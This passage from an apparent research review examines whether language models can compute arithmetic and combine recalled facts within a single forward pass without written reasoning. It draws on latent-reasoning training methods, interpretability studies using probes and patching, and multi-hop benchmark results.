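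That took 4,106 rounds of updates, and the network was trained on the correct next state of the grid for every round. A transformer that answers immediately has no such grid and can't run for thousands of rounds. Wei is probably right that the difficulty comes from the combination of task and network rather than from multiplication alone, but this doesn't refute the explanation of why the transformer failed.

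### Vectors in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model switches to text and answers. It writes no readable reasoning steps, but each vector gives it an extra forward pass that can use the results of the one before.

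Training follows the schedule of Stepwise Internalization, except that vectors take the place of the deleted steps. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on word problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". They also trained versions without some of the parts:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
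| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Vectors from the start, no gradual replacement | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Steps gradually deleted, nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Steps gradually replaced by identical pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Steps gradually replaced by vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |

On ProsQA, nearly all the gain comes from removing the steps gradually, and the vectors add little. Stepwise Internalization, which has no vectors, scored 98.2%. On word problems, the model with vectors scored ten points higher than the one with pause tokens, but only four points higher than Stepwise Internalization, which scored 30% and removes the steps on a finer schedule.

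Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can represent several paths at once, whereas written steps commit the model to one. In one puzzle, the model gave its most likely next step a probability of 33% after one vector. After two vectors, it gave 87% to a step on a different branch. Their explanation may well describe what Coconut does, but it can't be the reason for the high score, since models without vectors solved the puzzles equally well.

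### Whether the vectors carry the steps

If the vectors hold intermediate results, replacing them with vectors from another question should spoil the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested this on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping written steps between questions changed 53 to 75% of the answers. Swapping Coconut's vectors changed 8 to 23% and barely affected accuracy. With Llama 3, for example, swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 63% to 43%, while swapping vectors left it at 61%.

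Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere. That seems right for these models on this test. But many MMLU questions need recall more than a chain of steps, and the models had learned to use the vectors on logic puzzles, so the vectors may have had little to store. The result does not explain away the ten points on word problems, where Zhang and colleagues reproduced Coconut's original score.

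Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task that does require a chain of steps. Given a list of numbers, the model has to multiply the first by the second, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50, then do the same with the result and the next number. From 7, 9 and 4 it should get 14 and then 7. Liang and Pan tested CODI, a method related to Coconut. CODI trains one network both to write out the steps before answering and to answer after a few vectors instead. It also trains the hidden state just before the answer to be closer to the one the network has after writing out the steps.

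With two hops, the network worked step by step. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result (14 in the example) from the vectors. When they replaced the hidden state at the first vector with one from another problem that ended in the same number, the network gave the other problem's answer 80% of the time. With three hops, both intermediate results appeared in most of the networks they trained. With four to 31 hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate results appeared. Allowing up to 20 vectors or seven layers made no consistent difference.

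The network could still solve some long chains because many multiplications lose information when only the remainder after dividing by 50 is kept. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so the earlier result hardly matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information, so the answer depends mostly on the last few numbers, and a 31-hop chain can effectively be much shorter. When the divisor is prime, no multiplier loses information. On chains of up to 31 hops, CODI scored 91% with the divisor 48 and 9% with the prime 41, while a network that wrote out its steps scored 100% with both. A network trained on answers alone scored 46% and 5%.

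A second task, which replaced arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, showed the same pattern. The networks were tiny, most with three layers, so the limit of two or three full steps is weak evidence about large models. The dependence on lost information is more likely to apply to them, and is a reason to check how much of a long chain a test really requires.

### What internalising costs

All these methods need worked steps, or something equivalent, for training. A short program can produce these steps for multiplication. GSM8K has only about 7,000 training problems, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 400,000 more, with solutions. Without the gradual replacement of written steps, Coconut did no better on word problems than a model trained on answers alone.

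Training is also long and unreliable. A nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens of written steps, and removing eight tokens per pass takes about 31 passes through 808,000 problems. In one pair of runs that differed only in their random starting point, just one model learned nine-digit multiplication.

A model trained this way tends to handle only one task. The published code for Stepwise Internalization, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, trains a separate model for each number of digits. The stated reason is to keep the experiments controlled, so this does not prove that one model couldn't handle several lengths. But the high scores from 2024 are for factors of the same length as those in the training data, and learning to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps did not also teach a model to solve word problems.

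## 2024 to 2026: how a model's layers carry out arithmetic

Most of the models that learned to work without written steps were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of one kind of problem. General-purpose language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and by 2024 they could do some of it in a single forward pass. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, correctly answers 99% of sums of three numbers up to 100 without writing any steps.

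Researchers use two main tools to find out how a model's layers carry out arithmetic. A probe is a simple formula, fitted on many examples, that estimates a value, such as an intermediate result, from a hidden state. Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another problem to see whether the answer changes. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so patching usually gives stronger evidence.

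### Numbers as waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studied models that have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers called its embedding. The tokens themselves don't show that 42 is one less than 43, so a model has to learn this from text.

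To test whether an embedding shows which number it stands for, the researchers fitted a probe on the embeddings of 95% of the numbers, then used it to identify each of the other 5% from among all thousand. They tried probes that represented the value along a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, in binary digits and in waves. The wave probe was almost perfect on nearly all the models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings, its accuracy fell to zero.

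Each wave can be pictured as a turning clock hand, because the height of the hand's tip traces a sine wave. A hand that goes round once every ten numbers points the same way for 7, 17 and 27, so it shows a number's last digit. A hand that goes round once every thousand numbers shows its rough size. Adding a number means turning the hand further. Turning the ten-number hand 6 steps and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. Kadlčík and colleagues cite earlier studies that found calculations of this kind, first in a small transformer trained to add and keep only a remainder, and later in a pretrained language model.

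OLMo 2 32B showed little of the wave pattern but still got 99.95% of additions right, so other ways of encoding numbers must also work. Flawed embeddings explain some mistakes. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But fewer than one in ten of the Llama models' addition errors involved a misread number, so most of their errors must arise in the layers after the embedding.

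### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single addition through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They first trained a second network to imitate part of the calculation in each layer. This network uses 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". The researchers then diagrammed which features activated which others for one prompt, and checked such diagrams by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

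For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for a sum near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates one for a sum that ends in 5.

Together the two paths give 95. The nearest other numbers that end in 5 are 85 and 105, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. Neither path needs a separate carry, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9 = 15.

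When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, which appears many times in the model's training text, but the diagram showed the same two paths as before. A model's explanation of a calculation it did without written steps is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model had learned a piece of addition that it could reuse in different contexts, and had not just memorised strings like "36+59=95".

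*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about other models by examining individual neurons, the smallest units of the network. Each important neuron responded to a particular pattern in the inputs, and the models needed many of these neurons together to answer correctly. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a memorised list of answers. The heuristics accumulated gradually during training.

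A method like this suits addition better than multiplication. An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but not the middle digits of a long product, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without reasoning tokens did excellently on addition and averages, but still struggled with multiplication and division. None scored above 60% on those, even when graded on how close their answers were. Models that reasoned in writing did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

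Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their diagrams also describe the imitation network, which doesn't perfectly match the original model. The swap in the journal citation is good evidence that the last-digit path is real, but we can't tell from the study how often the model adds this way.

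### Where in the network the work happens

A model could add three numbers, A, B and C, in two stages, computing A + B at the position of B, before it reaches C, and adding C later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *All for One* by removing as much of the model's calculation as they could while keeping the answer correct.

For the first 15 layers, the researchers replaced each token's hidden state with its average over many other sums of the same form. In a three-number sum, the average for 42 still represents the number 42 but contains nothing about the other two numbers. In the next two layers, they let only the last position, where the model produces its answer, read from the others. In the remaining layers, the last position could no longer read from the others. The modified model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right, so it did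 not need an earlier position to compute A + B. It could do all the adding at the last position, in the last 15 layers.

Models process word problems in much the same order and at similar layers, but with an extra stage. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used short problems, such as one about someone who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In Llama 3 8B, the operation (here, addition) reaches the last position around layers 13 and 14. The numbers reach it in layers 15 and 16, the same two layers in which Mamidanna and colleagues had to let information through. The calculation starts around layer 18.

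Cheng and colleagues confirmed this order by patching. They inserted hidden states from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. At layer 14, this made 18 (11 + 7) more likely, so the operation had transferred without the numbers. At layer 18, the answer became 8, because by then the hidden state held everything from the first problem. They also inserted hidden states from a problem with letters, whose answer was x − y, into a problem that required 5 + 3. The model then gave 2 a higher probability than 8. The model had represented "subtract the second from the first" in a form that works for any numbers.

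Cheng and colleagues call this sequence "abstract-then-compute" and also found it in two Qwen models from Alibaba. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar order for bare sums such as 143 + 81, where early layers identify the task and the correct result appears in late layers. If the arithmetic starts halfway through the model, only the remaining layers are available for the steps.

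### Intermediate results

Some calculations produce an intermediate result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the rest of the expression, activate a further calculation that uses the 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models reuse the same basic sums, sometimes as an answer and sometimes as a step.

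Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for such results in various mixed expressions, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. They copied hidden states from a real calculation into a blank one, such as 0 + (0 − 0), and checked which number the model produced. They could read the original numbers at their own positions up to about layer 30. From about layer 31, they could read intermediate and final results, but only at the last position. Like Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-14B first gathers the numbers in one place and then computes.

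For expressions of the form (A − B) + (C − D), the two differences were readable in 47% and 36% of problems, on average from layer 32. The final answer was readable in 81%, from about layer 36. When the researchers disabled the 16 attention heads in layer 36 that mattered most to the calculation, the differences stayed readable, but the rate for the final answer fell to 26%. Disabling the 16 most important heads in layer 33 lowered the rate for the final answer to 27% and the rates for the differences to 35% and 33%.

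Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that the later layers build the final answer from the two differences. The order in which the numbers appear supports this. The second knockout is weaker evidence. It ruined most of the final answers but hardly affected one of the differences, so it may simply have stopped some of the original numbers from reaching the last position. The researchers saw intermediate results turn into final ones only for certain kinds of expression.

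The gap between layers 32 and 36 suggests that a step takes three or four layers. If so, there is room for only a few steps, since the layers whose second calculation helped the answer at the last position were 31 to 37. In a separate test without written steps, accuracy fell from 45% on expressions built up in four rounds to 15% on those built up in seven. The number of layers was not the only limit, because extra training on two- and three-round expressions, concentrated on the parts of the network that mattered most, raised these scores to 86% and 33%.

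### Setting a problem up and computing the answer

A wrong answer to a word problem may come from choosing the wrong operations or from carrying them out badly. Cheng and colleagues separated the two by asking for different parts of the solution. They used GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and SVAMP, a set of one-step problems that often include irrelevant numbers. The last column of this table shows how many percentage points models gained on GSM8K when they could write out their reasoning, averaged over four models with 7 to 32 billion weights:

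| Task | Example | Answer | Gain from CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour. How much for 50 minutes? | 10 | 63 |
| Computing only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 59 |
| Setting up, with numbers | Same as the whole problem | 12 × (50/60) | 18 |
| Setting up, with letters | Weng earns $x an hour. How much for y minutes? | x × (y/60) | 7 |

Without written reasoning, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, correctly set up 77% of the problems written with letters. Written reasoning raised its computing score by 58 percentage points, so it scored at most 42% without it. Llama 3 8B set up 46% correctly and scored at most 35% on computing, also without written reasoning. On SVAMP, even models with 1 and 3 billion weights did well at computing, often better than at setting up problems. They found single operations easy but had trouble doing several in one pass.

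Cheng and colleagues conclude that low scores without CoT come mostly from poor calculation rather than poor reasoning. However, their comparison favours setting up the expression over calculating its value. An expression such as 12 × (50/60) takes several tokens, so the model can build on the part it has already written, while the answer, 10, takes only one.

Results for Llama 3 8B also suggest that part of the difficulty of word problems is having to set up the calculation in the same pass as doing it. Cheng and colleagues gave the model word problems that require two additions or subtractions of numbers up to 50, and it got 16.5% right. Mamidanna and colleagues gave it the same four patterns of addition and subtraction as bare expressions, with numbers up to 100. It got 99% right for A + B + C, 93% for A + B − C, 75% for A − B − C and 30% for A − B + C, which averages 74%. The prompts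 differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the setup matters.

### When a model can write its steps

A model that writes out its reasoning might still have worked out the answer beforehand. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* with problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They first reported that models solve one-step parts, like B, before the chain of thought begins, and harder parts during it. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), concludes instead that models work out even the one-step parts mainly while they write.

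The researchers fitted separate probes for every layer and position in nine models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Before the written steps began, the best probe for B was right in 29 to 67% of problems, depending on the model. For A, which takes two steps to compute, the best probe was right in 18 to 26%. The figure for A was the same, 17.8%, in five of the nine models, which suggests that those probes detected no information about A and output a common digit. Once the written steps began, probes identified both values with 93 to 100% accuracy.

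Patching supported the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping hidden states in the written steps changed the final answer, while swapping those in the question had little effect. Some other models, however, made slight use of what they had computed about B while reading the question.

The prompt contained three solved examples with written steps, so the models did not need to compute anything early. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they can write out steps, but provides little evidence about what they could do if they had to answer immediately.

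### Steps or shortcuts

Finding the intermediate result 9 inside a model as it solves (4 + 5) × 3 does not show that models work through longer chains step by step. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested this with chains of additions and subtractions, such as m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-type networks from scratch on chains of up to five steps. The networks had to give only the remainder after division by 23, which kept the numbers small.

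When the equations were always in the order a person would solve them, the network got every chain of up to five steps right. It also solved 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains, although it had never trained on chains that long. Patching showed that the network computed each result at the end of its equation, then read that result at the next equation in slightly higher layers. The network failed completely when the researchers limited attention to the six tokens of the current equation, but recovered once attention could reach the previous result. Twelve layers are therefore enough for a seven-step chain if the network spreads the work over the positions of the text, which Llama 3 8B did not need to do in its three-number sums.

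Lin and colleagues then trained a network on the same chains with the equations shuffled. Its accuracy on five-step chains fell to about 40%, even when the test equations came in the convenient order. The errors depended on how many equations subtract a variable, as in z = 11 − m. The table shows the accuracy for equations in the convenient order:

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
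|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

With 23 possible answers, guessing gives about 4%. Lin and colleagues explain the pattern with this example:

- m = 16 − 5
- z = 11 − m
- b = z + 22

Step by step, m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. The shortcut skips m and z and combines the numbers using the signs in front of them, which gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. If the second equation had been z = m − 11, the shortcut would have given the correct answer, 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. It fails on 11 − m because subtracting m reverses the signs of both 16 and 5.

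The shortcut explains why the order of the equations hardly affected this network, since a sum is the same in any order. It also shows that these chains need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Reversing signs where needed gives −16 + 5 + 11 + 22 = 22, and a network could add those four numbers in parallel without computing m or z. The network trained on shuffled equations learned neither this method nor the step-by-step one.

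Large models showed a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues gave three-step chains to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 70 and 72 billion weights, and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o scored nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable and about 30% when two did, whatever the order of the equations. It scored higher than that 30% on nine-step chains with no subtracted variable, although a model that worked through the steps one by one should do worse on nine steps than on three.

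Lin and colleagues conclude that large models, too, probably rely on shortcuts. This is the most likely explanation for the results on long chains of additions, but the researchers measured only the large models' scores and did not look inside them. GPT-4o's 30% is also well above guessing, so it may have solved some of the hard chains without shortcuts. Weaknesses with subtraction can also disappear with training. Llama 3 8B scored 30% on A − B + C, while its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 98%.

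## 2024 to 2026: chaining facts recalled from memory

Chains can also consist of recalled facts, as in Greenblatt's question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The first hop leads from Tesla to 86, and the second from 86 to radon. The number 86 is the bridge, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Models can often recall each fact in such a pair separately but can't combine them in a single forward pass.

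### Why the order of the layers matters

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so some layers may hold a fact that others lack. Suppose a 32-layer model arrives at 86 in layer 20, but the weights that link 86 to radon are in layers 8 to 12. Those layers have already run, so the model fails even though its weights store both facts. If the model wrote down "86", the number would pass through layers 8 to 12 in the next forward pass.

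To answer immediately, the model has to recall the first fact in its early layers and have the second stored in later layers. No fixed arrangement suits every question, because the same fact can come first or second. "Element 86 is radon" comes second in the Tesla question but first in "Who discovered element 86?" To answer both kinds reliably, a model would need to store many facts in both early and later layers.

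Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found signs of this problem in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They inserted each layer's hidden state at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. If the model described Lennon, that layer already contained the bridge.

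When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable around layer 9 on average, and the answer around layer 14. When the model could recall both facts but answered wrongly, the bridge appeared later, around layer 12. But the method found the bridge in fewer than half of this model's questions. In two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions than on successful ones, so a late bridge can't explain every failure.

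A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Biran and colleagues reran the failed questions and copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so the layers in between processed it a second time. This produced the correct answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the text. Some of these correct answers may be luck, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. The rest suggest that the model had the second fact, but in layers before the one where the bridge appeared.

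### Testing the two hops

A few months earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they compared this prompt with one about another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the hidden state at the end of the title pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the song was his. At the best layer, it did in 71% of cases in the model with 7 billion weights and 78% in the one with 70 billion, against 50% by chance.

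To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared again with 50% by chance. Both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

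So only the first hop improved with model size. This fits what Press and colleagues found in 2022, that larger models recall more single facts without getting much better at combining them. But these percentages count every change in the right direction, including any too small to affect the answer.

In their follow-up on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues counted correct answers. They dropped every question whose opening name and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. They also dropped a question if the model could still answer it without the name, for example when "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" became "the year the person was born". The final set had 7,232 questions, and the researchers scored each model only on those for which it knew both facts:

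| Bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With written steps, GPT-4o got 92.8% right. About 96% of the questions have a year as their bridge, so the overall scores mostly measure performance on that kind. A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on country questions because training text often mentions facts about a country together. The 86 in the Tesla question is more like a year, because many otherwise unrelated people and things share that number.

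Without these precautions, average scores on a similar mix of questions were about three times as high. For 85% of the questions in the set that Press and colleagues used in 2022, the opening name and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection.

### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by teaching models made-up facts. In one pair of facts, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243.

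All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. The two open models gave the correct answers no higher probability than answers picked at random from other questions.

The order of the layers can't be the only reason. If training put each fact in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into only the middle ones, but the score stayed at chance. They then trained a hidden state to represent the bridge, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

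The models did combine invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, then asked for details of her favourite language, such as who created it. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly.

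No earlier text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so this is the clearest evidence that a language model can combine two facts in one forward pass. The score is still low compared with the roughly 65% that a model would have reached if it combined the facts whenever it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the model learns the two facts using different representations of the name that links them. From "Russ is married to Hay", a model learns to produce a hidden state that makes it write "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns how to respond to "Hay" as an input word. Nothing in this training makes that hidden state usable in place of the input word. That would explain why two invented facts don't combine, but not why an invented fact and a real one sometimes do.

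### Newer models on two and three hops

In January 2026, Greenblatt reported much higher scores with real facts. His questions start with a fact that is a whole number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number then leads to an element, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in a certain year. A third hop might go from the state to its flower, or from the winner to the day of the month they were born. For example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question that goes from Alexander Pushkin's age at death to a state and then to its flower.

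| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Filler tokens in the prompt raised the scores of Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since solved multi-hop questions that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

Guessing could score up to about 5%, so GPT-4's three-hop score may come entirely from guesses. Greenblatt left out descriptions that work like names, such as "the 17th US president", because text so often introduces Andrew Johnson that way that a question using the description requires little more than one hop. To check that the questions were fair, he gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on, and it got 96.8% right. It also knew 99.7% of the single facts, so missing knowledge explains almost none of its failures without written steps.

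Scores depend heavily on which facts are tested. On a two-hop set with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. Gemini 3 Pro's large lead on the main set may therefore come partly from better recall of award winners, as Greenblatt tentatively suggests.

Greenblatt also tested a prediction from January 2023 by Leo Gao, an AI researcher, who expected language models to keep struggling to combine facts without written steps and proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro got it right in 80% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in none.

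Larger sets of similar questions showed the same drop. Opus 4.5 got 86% right when it had to add two recalled numbers, but 7% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. Either model can easily name element 82 when given the number, but the task becomes hard when the model must first work out 82 without writing it down.

### Could the answers be memorised?

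Some of these correct answers may still come from memory or a shortcut, and a model can use a shortcut alongside real reasoning. Balesni and colleagues note that Lindsey's team at Anthropic found both two-hop circuits and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The experiment with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen rules out memorised answers. But the model had only 8 billion weights, and facts learned in a short round of extra training may not behave like those learned from ordinary text.

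The follow-up by Yang and colleagues used ordinary facts, but its filter had to rely on public documents because the companies don't publish their training data. The researchers therefore made two further checks. First, they used Google Search to look for the names together anywhere on the web, and the high scores for certain kinds of question persisted. Second, they tested OLMo 7B, an open model whose makers published its training text in the order it was used, so they could confirm that the opening name and the answer never appeared together in that text. Of 110 questions for which it knew both facts and was probably not guessing, OLMo answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those cases, it learned the single facts before the combined answer. Memorisation is a poor explanation for these successes, though there were few of them.

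To make memorised answers unlikely, Greenblatt used combinations so odd that hardly anyone would have written about them, such as Tesla's age at death and radon. He didn't search any training text to check. The effect of the filler tokens also suggests that the answers weren't memorised, since a memorised answer shouldn't need the extra computation that the tokens allow.

Older models' low scores also suggest that the rise to 60% is a real improvement in combining facts. GPT-4 got 10% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, which usually have a number as their bridge, and GPT-4o got 6% on Yang and colleagues' carefully filtered questions about years. The two tests differ in many ways, but GPT-4 should have done better on Greenblatt's questions if they were easy to answer from memory.

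### What the training text has to contain

Knowing two facts well is not enough for a model to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Everyone had biographies that stated single facts, but only one group also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as a person's friend and that friend's birthday.

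Models trained on biographies alone recalled about 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. With the best mix of combined texts, they correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group. They answered only 1 to 2% of those questions correctly for people outside that group under all nine mixes tested, and they failed at three-hop questions about people in either group.

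The 76% is weak evidence of reasoning. The texts that helped described a person's friend without naming the friend, so a model could learn to link the person directly to those details. Texts that named the friend, and so spelled out both hops, did not help on their own. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

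Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the second fact matters most. They trained an eight-layer network on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The table shows how it did on new questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | Perfect |
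| Learned only on its own | Used in training questions | Improved late in training |
| Used in training questions | Learned only on its own | Near chance |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | Near chance |

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had reached a similar result by removing certain facts from the second position in every training question. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, although they had appeared in other roles during training. The more often a fact had come second in training, the sooner the model learned to answer new questions that used it that way.

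Zhang, Wang and their colleagues looked inside their network to find out why. When it recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for facts that came second in two-hop questions during training.

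To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. The network then did much better on the questions it had failed, although the extra training contained no two-hop questions. This supports Balesni and colleagues' idea about the form of the bridge. It also suggests that their attempt to put facts in the right layers failed because the model had learned to find the second fact only from a written name, even though that fact was high enough in the network.

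The same explanation fits their one success. Ordinary text must often refer to Scala indirectly and then mention its creator, so that fact had probably appeared in second position many times in Llama 3 8B's training text, while Hay's birthplace had never appeared there. If this is right, the model should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, but Balesni and colleagues tested only the opposite order. Their result also shows that Karmim and colleagues' finding doesn't apply to every part of the chain, since the person at the start had never appeared in a combined text.

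One remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that the second run can use every fact the first could. This worked in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' network, but in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost no questions whose bridge was absent from the two-hop training examples. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that turn the bridge back into the form of an input word before the second run. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer, but when they were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

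### How the data grows with each hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many examples a network needs as chains get longer. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". A two-hop question asks who is the teacher of someone's instructor. The network also saw sample questions, and the researchers tested it on combinations that it had not seen:

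| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With these amounts, the network got at least 94% of new questions right. With half as many four-hop questions, it got only 6% right. (The researchers didn't look for the smallest number of two-hop questions that would work.)

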